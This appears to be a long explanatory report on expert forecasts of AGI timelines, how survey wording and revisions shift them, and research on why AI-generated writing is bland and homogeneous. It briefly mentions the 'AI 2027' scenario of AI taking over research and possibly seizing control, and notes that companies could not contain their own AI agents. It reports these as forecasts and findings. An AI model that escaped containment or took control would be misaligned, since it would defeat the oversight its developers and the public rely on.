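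| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all desk work | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |

### How the question changes the answer

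In a single survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when every occupation could be automated. The resulting dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of hard intellectual problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind.

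The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The panel's answers therefore imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). By the same rough arithmetic, the chance is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The institute's heading, which says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", is easy to misread as giving even odds by that date.

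Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 AI researchers polled by Cybernews, an online publication, in October 2026 held this view. The definition required a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, but it set no conditions on cost and did not require the system to match people in every occupation. The sample is small, but the result shows why a statement that "experts expect AGI by" some year is nearly useless without a definition of AGI.

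Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field. The AI Impacts survey may have the opposite bias. Only 10 per cent of the people contacted replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Having fewer company researchers in the survey could therefore make its predicted dates later. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

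### The revisions of November 2026

None of the large panels had seen METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic when they gave these dates. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of that report. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

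Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. Most of the methods draw on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of those data are employees' estimates of their own productivity, which the group admits may be too high.

Others who follow the question closely have moved in the same direction, though not all as far. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that others are overreacting. Before METR's report, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, had cited tentative extrapolations in which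 AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The new AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. That is a substantial assumption now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and, The Indian Express reports, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him. If they follow through, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher, but the forecast would be untested because its assumption had not held.

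### From a capability to changed lives

All the dates so far are for when machines will have certain abilities. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Scott Alexander is one of the few forecasters who estimate the delay between AI being able to do most knowledge work and its widespread use for that work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He gives a one in four chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point, and an even chance that it will within ten. Adding his two medians gives a date of about 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs, even though he helped to write "AI 2027". He bases the comparison on the personal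 computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panel to rate the impact AI will have had by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35 per cent chance, level 9 a 24 per cent chance and level 10 an 11 per cent chance. Levels 9 and 10 correspond closely to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, so these experts gave it about a 35 per cent chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave it about 32 per cent. Both groups' estimates had risen since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters' had risen more.

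This is odd, because the same experts' answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the figures for impact are averages, which a few very confident people can pull up, while those for AGI are medians. Some experts may also expect AI to transform the world without beating top professionals in every desk job.

Economists expect much less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios of AI progress to 2030. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the sample included 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. In the forecasts, slow progress added essentially nothing to growth, and moderate progress added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress towards something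 like AGI, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the fastest scenarios also involved a fall in the share of people in the labour force.

An economy growing at 4 per cent a year for twenty years ends up about 47 per cent larger than one growing at 2 per cent. That is a large difference, but it is far from explosive growth. So the economists' main doubt is about AI's effects, and news of more capable models would not remove it, because their rapid scenario already assumes such models.

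GDP may also be a poor measure of how much AI changes human life. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that life expectancy would rise by ten years if AI progresses rapidly. That gain would barely show up in GDP.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. He was wrong by at least forty years. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after their prediction.

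A year before Simon's book, a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They expected one of the three revolutions, "cybernation" (the combination of computers and automatic machinery), to produce almost unlimited output with ever less human labour. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, because jobs would no longer provide one. American unemployment then fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. The machines of the 1960s could do far less than the group supposed, and most people whose jobs disappeared found others.

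Geoffrey Hinton's mistake is more instructive because he was nearly right about the technology. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now match radiologists on many narrow image-reading tasks. But hospitals still compete to hire radiologists, who also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image reading.

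These cases, which sceptics often cite, are not a fair sample of past forecasts. People remember them because they were extravagant, and rarely retell cautious predictions that came true. The researchers whom Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013, for example, made a forecast that was not extravagant. They gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, close to what the large panels say now (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*).

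### Forecasts that came too late

Recent panels have more often predicted AI milestones too late. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

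The spring 2026 panel was much closer on programming. It forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks, at 80 per cent success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. But on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of about 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the progress that experts expected by December had already happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

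The dates in the AI Impacts survey have also moved steadily closer:

| Year of survey | Even odds of machines better and cheaper at every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the expected date came 17 years closer. If a group's forecasts were as good as its information allowed, it should revise them earlier about as often as later. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that researchers had been reacting too slowly to new information. But this run covers only four surveys, and most of the change came in a single jump after the release of ChatGPT, which could have been a genuine surprise.

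Even the forecasters with the shortest timelines underestimated AI progress in 2026. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of the speed-up the group now infers from METR's report at less than 4 per cent. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration either. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to an international panel that reviews the field every five years, few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be now.

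The forecasts that expected progress too soon were about work in general, in the case of Simon and the memorandum, or a whole profession, in Hinton's case. Those that expected it too late were about scores on particular tests. Developers can aim at a test once it exists, and have a strong incentive to, whereas nobody can train a system directly for the job of radiologist in a particular hospital. The record is therefore a reason to expect test results sooner than panels do, and to allow more time than enthusiasts do between a test result and a changed profession.

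### "AI 2027" and its authors' marks

"AI 2027" is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly, though readers often take the title as the authors' prediction. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. The other authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that every detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole.

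The AI Futures Project's dates first moved later and then moved earlier again. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027" had. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) gives the new central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and remarks that the original scenario had seemed close to fortune-telling. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November jump followed. The group deserves credit for changing its mind in public, but if one report can move a forecaster's median by about three years, any single date from that forecaster is very uncertain.

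The group also compares its scenario with events. In February 2026 it estimated that progress was at roughly two thirds of the pace in "AI 2027", according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Some of the scenario's predictions scored poorly. The largest error was its prediction that AI would become more salient to the public. This had not happened in the survey the authors chose as their measure, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong one. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which it had not done. The leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, since they could not keep their own AI agents contained.

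Self-grading like this has some value, because the predictions were public and dated, and the authors list misses that a careless reader would not have noticed. But it isn't independent, because the authors choose which measures count and how to combine them. In August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, which changed the pace they calculated. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs to their forecasting model.

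The larger problem is that the grades cover only the part of the scenario that has already happened. It could be accurate about benchmark scores, revenue and computing power in 2026 and still be completely wrong about what follows when AI takes over research. High marks so far are a reason to listen to the authors about next year's models, but they are weak evidence about whether those models will seize control of the world.

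### How much probability the forecasts support

An uncommitted reader can't average these dates, because they refer to different things. Three separate questions are more useful: will AI be able to do nearly all mental work by 2040, will it then be in wide use by 2050, and will its effects be as large as those of the industrial revolution?

Only the first part is based on many forecasts. For the second, Alexander's even odds of a gap under ten years are a reasonable start, and raising them to 60 per cent allows for AI that arrives well before 2040. The 75 per cent for the third is a guess that allows for the economists' doubts that even very capable AI would raise growth much. Multiplying these two figures gives 45 per cent.

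| Source for the first part | AI can do nearly all mental work by 2040 | Transformation by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| AI Impacts survey | about 45 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Alexander | about 65 per cent | 29 per cent |
| AI Futures Project | about 90 per cent | 41 per cent |

*The last three figures for 2040 are rough readings from the dates those forecasters gave, and their definitions differ.*

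These results are probably too low, because they leave out AI that transforms life without ever mastering all mental work, and AI that arrives after 2040 and spreads quickly. The experts who implied a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 gave a 35 per cent chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater by 2040. But that 35 per cent is an average of quick judgements on an unfamiliar scale, and early forecasters of automation repeatedly underestimated how long it takes to change a profession.

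Such a reader could reasonably put the chance of transformation by 2050 anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent, or at about one in three if forced to pick a single figure. These figures assume that companies can keep paying for progress, that no war or long deliberate halt interrupts it, and that "transformation" has Karnofsky's meaning. If it meant only a change as large as electricity, the figure should be well above half, since the experts gave about a 70 per cent chance of a change at least that large by 2040.

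A reader who puts the probability below 10 per cent would need a specific reason to think that nearly all these panels have set it too high, even though their recent errors on AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates. An estimate above 70 per cent would require confidence both that AI will soon take over its own development and that hospitals, courts and factories will reorganise around it within about twenty years.

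## Why AI output is called bland, and what the tests show

Many people doubt forecasts of transformation because the AI text they see every day is tidy and fluent but all sounds alike. Whether this sameness is evidence against a later transformation depends partly on its cause.

If you ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, it will probably say that time is a river. The answer isn't wrong and may be well written, but it is bland because most people who ask get much the same one. Blandness is different from low quality. A bus timetable is better for looking like every other timetable, and a clumsy poem may be bad even if it is unlike any other. Blandness is also different from error, since a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle is wrong however lively its prose.

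It takes many answers to show that a model is bland, although one can be enough to show an error or bad writing. Homogenisation, the growing similarity of people's work when they use the same models, also shows only across many examples. A teacher who marks thirty essays that students wrote with AI will notice a similarity that no student could see from their own essay alone.

### The charge, from blurry copies to slop

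The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) made the best-known version of the charge in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, where he argued that a language model keeps the gist of the web and fills the gaps with something plausible. He compared it to a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine stored one image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. An image program replaces a lost pixel with the average of the neighbouring pixels, and Chiang thought ChatGPT did much the same with paragraphs.

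Chiang also said that his analogy with lossy copying would no longer apply if a model's writing became good enough to train new models. By that test the analogy has partly failed, because developers now often train models on text that other models wrote. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites research in which models trained repeatedly on such text lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. He had compared such training to making photocopies of photocopies, and the comparison still holds for variety, if not for usefulness.

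In a later essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of many choices. A writer makes perhaps ten thousand in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. If it averages other writers' choices, the result is "really bland", and if it imitates one writer, the result is derivative.

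Chiang allows for an exception in cases like that of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E, repeatedly revising his instructions, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that someone who works like this could deserve to be called an artist. But he doubts that companies want to build tools for such people, because the companies make their money from programs that produce a lot for little effort.

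He also objects that a language model has no intention to communicate and so isn't really using language at all. Experiments on readers can't settle this objection, because it isn't about how the writing reads.

The novelist Ray Nayler (2023) is more worried about audiences. In *AI and the Rise of Mediocrity*, he grants that AI is useful for lists, notes and passable essays, but expects it to fill the world with "grindingly average texts". He says it will never write a great novel, and that the greater danger is that people will learn to settle for less. He compares this to supermarket tomatoes, which seem acceptable until one tastes a good one. His claim is hard to test with readers' ratings, because he thinks AI will damage the taste those ratings depend on.

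"Slop" became the popular word for all this. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison published a post headed "Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content". By his definition, the same paragraph can be slop to someone who never asked for it and useful to someone who did, while Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year in 2025, defined it by low quality and, usually, large quantity. The word has since spread to arguments about the future of humanity. *Slopworld 2035* is a scenario in which AI that is less intelligent than people ruins the world through hype, greed and overconfidence.

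Chiang's 2024 essay drew many replies. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was not yet writing good poetry, but thought that the reason was still unknown and that the technology had no built-in limit preventing it. *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* points out that other people had already made arguments much like Chiang's. This is an unfair jab, but people who call AI output bland usually don't measure how varied human work is.

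### How training favours the familiar answer

A language model gives a probability to each possible way of continuing a text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so rare continuations sometimes appear. But developers also train the model on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that, of two equally correct answers, people favour the one to which an untuned model gave a higher probability. This preference is usually called typicality bias, and the resulting loss of variety is called mode collapse.

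Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues worked out the consequence in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Training on ratings rewards a model for answers that people score highly, and penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Let *p* be an answer's probability before this training, *R* its rating, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best compromise between the two aims is:

*new probability ∝ p × e^(R/β)*

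Now suppose that the rating has two parts. One is the answer's real quality, *q*. The other is a bonus for familiarity, *α* ln *p*, where *α* is the strength of the raters' bias. Substituting these for *R* gives:

*new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β)*

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If *α* equals *β*, the power is 2. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to finish "Time is a".

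| Continuation | Before | Squared (*α* = *β*) | Cubed (*α* = 2*β*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 50 per cent | 65.8 per cent | 78.1 per cent |
| thief | 30 per cent | 23.7 per cent | 16.9 per cent |
| weaver | 20 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 5.0 per cent |

*Each column adds up to 100 per cent.*

Squaring raises the chance that two people get the same answer from 38 to 50 per cent. The effect grows over a longer piece. If a story involved ten such choices, the chance of getting the most common option every time would rise from about one in a thousand to about one in 66.

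Collecting more ratings would not solve the problem, because the ratings would still measure a real preference for the familiar. That preference can be reasonable. Someone who asks how to word a condolence card probably wants something conventional. But the same training also shapes answers to requests for something new, where favoring the familiar is a problem.

### Why a typical answer is not an average

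Chiang's defenders and critics disagree about the word "average". If half the front doors in a town are red and half are blue, their average colour is purple, but a program that samples from those doors will paint a door red or blue. *A Mean Defense* (Bauman, 2025) makes this reply on behalf of artists who use AI. A model that has learned what faces look like generates a particular new face, possibly an unusual one, rather than a blurred blend of them all.

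Bauman is right about how the programs work, but the complaint still stands. A model that outputs "river" four times in five isn't averaging anything, yet most of its users get the same word. Chiang described a real pattern, but "average" is the wrong word for it, because people usually get the most common answer.

Bauman also says that blaming AI for dull pictures is like blaming a paintbrush for a boring painting. But an image generator, unlike a paintbrush, will complete a whole picture from five words. Most people accept what it gives them, so its default style affects the picture far more than a brush does.

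Nayler makes a different mistake when he says that creative work is about the least predictable next word. The least predictable way to finish "Time is a" would be something like "of" or a random string of letters. Good writing has to be surprising and make sense, so a developer can't fix blandness just by making a model choose words more randomly.

### What readers made of early AI writing

Two experiments from 2024 shaped the early debate. They used models that companies have long since replaced, so their results are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments did show that people can like bland writing.

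*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, describes an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing how the writers had worked. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher might want the story. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7 per cent more similar to one another than stories by people working alone.

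Each writer therefore had a good reason to use AI, but readers as a group got less variety. The writers couldn't have noticed this loss from their own stories, which were better. However, the stories were very short, and the writers couldn't discuss them with the model or ask it for something stranger.

Brian Porter and Édouard Machery compared human and AI poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and had ChatGPT write others in the same styles, using its first attempts. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which were human. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and tended to rate the AI's higher.

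The readers weren't experts, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand. When a human-written poem puzzled them, they took its difficulty as a sign that a machine had written it. Nayler could reasonably say that this is what he fears, but the result rules out the simple claim that readers find AI writing unpleasant.

### How alike the answers are

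Measuring how similar AI answers are requires many answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, using requests from real conversations with chatbots. They compared the answers with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two identical answers score 1 for similarity, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

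For 79 per cent of requests, a model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Qwen, another Chinese developer, wrote the same motto for a self-help page, although models from one developer might be expected to have more in common.

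In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that almost any answers to the same request look homogeneous when compared with answers to unrelated requests. Two people writing about time in English will use some of the same words even if their answers have nothing else in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

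| Pairs of AI answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05 per cent |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20 to 32 per cent |
| To the same request, with any ideas | 61 per cent |

*Figures from Schaeffer and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues. The last row is for a sampling method meant to increase variety.*

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But ordinary pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

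The two teams also disagree about how the answers cluster. In a chart of metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with some answers offering several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. These corrections make the original example less representative, but the answers about time were still very repetitive.

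Neither team measured how often people would say "river". The comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, so a model that uses it constantly might be reflecting human habit.

The best comparison with human writing so far uses stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write fiction. For each prompt they chose popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the writers were unlikely to have copied one another. Ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, all among the strongest models of early 2026.

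Annotators in India and Nigeria then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a human and a different model, they chose the model's story 91 per cent of the time. The annotators judged only 100 such sets of three, so the researchers used automated judges, which agreed with the annotators about 80 per cent of the time, to compare tens of thousands more. When the first story and one of the two options were by humans, the automated judges chose the human option only 31 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for most of the models was between 80 and 90 per cent.

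One objection is that this compares a crowd of people with a single author, and two stories by the same person might also resemble each other. But that doesn't explain why models from rival companies resemble one another more than they resemble people. A better objection is that forum users vote for stories that stand out, so popular stories may be more varied than ordinary human writing.

Thennal D K and Hatzel also found that larger and more heavily trained models wrote stories closer to human ones. The strongest models had converged on a generic story that was often closer to a given person's story than another person's story was. A model can therefore get better at writing a plausible human story while its stories remain much less varied than those of a group of people. This lack of variety would be easy to miss in any test where stories are judged one at a time.

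### Whether the method or the product is to blame

If blandness came from prediction itself, it should appear in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how predictable stories were to different models. Human continuations were typically two to four times as surprising to a model as its own. Some gap is expected, because a model's own text comes from its own probabilities, but the gap was larger in models with assistant training than in the corresponding base models.

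Fortier and colleagues tried to find the stage of training at which the sameness appears. Once a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it first on example requests with good answers, and then on ratings. In four openly available models, the sameness was already strong after the training on examples, so typicality bias in the ratings can't be the whole explanation.

They then tried to train a small base model to produce unusual ideas, using about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, 48 per cent of the model's answers still used "river". It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this, but a single river example was enough to strengthen the existing preference. So the training mostly brought out a preference the model already had.

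Their last experiment used no extra training. Given only the start of a sentence, base models compared time to things as odd as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help" in front of the same request, one model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and another compared it to a thief in 85 per cent. Base models can produce both unusual and familiar comparisons, but a few words in the voice of a helpful assistant make the familiar ones far more likely.

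This is strong evidence that base models can already give the bland answer before they are trained as assistants. It doesn't show that predicting text always leads to that answer, since the same models gave varied answers to a different prompt. Recent base models have also probably been trained on a lot of chatbot text from the web, so they may have learned that assistants tend to say "river". The experiments covered only five topics and used small models, and commercial assistants go through far more training.

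Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 current models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

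Zhang and colleagues proposed a cleverer prompt they called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each, and picks from the list. This helps because even the most typical list of jokes has to include more than the one familiar joke that a direct request typically produces. They reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request.

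The probabilities may contribute little, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking for many answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original version of verbalized sampling. If the probabilities are unnecessary, the remedy is even simpler than Zhang and colleagues thought, at least for short answers.

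Stories have proved harder to vary. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose more randomly, added little variety for models trained on ratings. One likely reason is that the probabilities they assign are already extreme. If a model gives one option a 99.9 per cent chance, doubling the temperature from its normal setting still leaves that option at about 97 per cent.

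Further training can change much more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models' output is too varied for a given task and other models' output is not varied enough, and that training on suitable examples can correct either fault. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon gave another example in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had graduates of creative writing programmes and leading AI models write short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

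Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT separately on the complete works of individual authors, typically for $81 per author. The same kind of expert readers now preferred the AI's passages, clearly for faithfulness to the author's style and more narrowly for writing quality. This change is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting text can produce only bland prose. Nayler's worry about ruined taste doesn't easily explain the change either, since these experts had disliked the AI's earlier work.

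Chiang can reasonably answer that he had already called imitation of one author derivative. A model trained on one novelist's books also has only one voice, so a million people using it would still sound alike. And a passage of a few hundred words is much easier to sustain than a novel.

The blandness of short AI-written pieces seems to come more from the defaults of current products than from a limit of the method. Companies sell an assistant meant to suit everyone, train it on what most raters like, and give it to people who type one line and take the first answer. Whether the same is true of whole stories is still unclear, because nobody has yet shown that a leading model can match the variety of a group of human writers.

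### The good AI writing that nobody notices

People form their opinion of AI writing from the examples they recognise as AI, and the bland ones are easier to recognise. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 AI-written articles, 700 bland and 300 good. If its editors spot 90 per cent of the bland ones but only 10 per cent of the good ones, they will identify 630 bland articles and 30 good ones, and conclude that 95 per cent of AI articles are bland when the true figure is 70 per cent. They will also credit people with the 270 good articles they missed.

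In the study of award-winning styles, a program for detecting AI writing flagged 97 per cent of the passages from models that had only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from models trained on an author's books. The program was also least likely to flag the passages that expert readers preferred.

People also judge work differently depending on who they think made it. Porter and Machery told some readers that a poem was by an AI and others that it was by a person. Readers who thought an AI had written it rated it lower, whoever the real author was. Some of this may be reasonable, because a reader who values a poem as one person speaking to another loses something on learning that an AI wrote it. But because the label itself lowers ratings, a low rating for work labelled as AI isn't evidence of bland wording.

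Supporters of AI can have the opposite bias, because they tend to show only its best work. In 2024 Scott Alexander had about 11,000 readers of his blog judge which of 50 pictures were by AI. The typical reader got 60 per cent right, and the readers' two favourite pictures were both by AI. But Alexander had picked good AI pictures and avoided obvious giveaways, so his test shows what AI can produce when someone with taste selects the results, as Bennett Miller did for his twenty images.

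Computer measurements of similarity don't depend on anyone recognizing AI text, because the researchers already know which texts came from a model. They are the main reason to believe that the sameness is real and not just people noticing the worst examples. But they still need human writing for comparison, which is becoming harder to get. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write answers for a small trial, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, and left them out. Researchers may soon have to rely on writing from before ChatGPT to find out how varied people's writing is without AI.

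## Whether mediocre results today count against transformation later

Many people doubt that AI will transform anything because the work they get from it in ordinary use is mediocre compared with what a competent person would produce. They argue that a change as large as the industrial revolution would take much better work, and that the shortfall will persist because it comes from how these systems operate, not from their being new.

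The argument needs all three. If cheap, mediocre work could transform an economy, its quality wouldn't matter much. And if the shortfall were about to disappear, results from 2026 would be little evidence about 2040.

### The view from ordinary work

Critics who use the tools themselves describe the weakness best. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White, a programmer and writer known for her criticism of cryptocurrencies, compared using AI tools to giving tasks to "an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern". When she had Claude proofread a newsletter, it listed eight faults. Four were real mistakes, and a fifth was inside a quotation. A coding assistant handled short, repetitive code well, but while she was building a browser extension it kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, and she turned it off.

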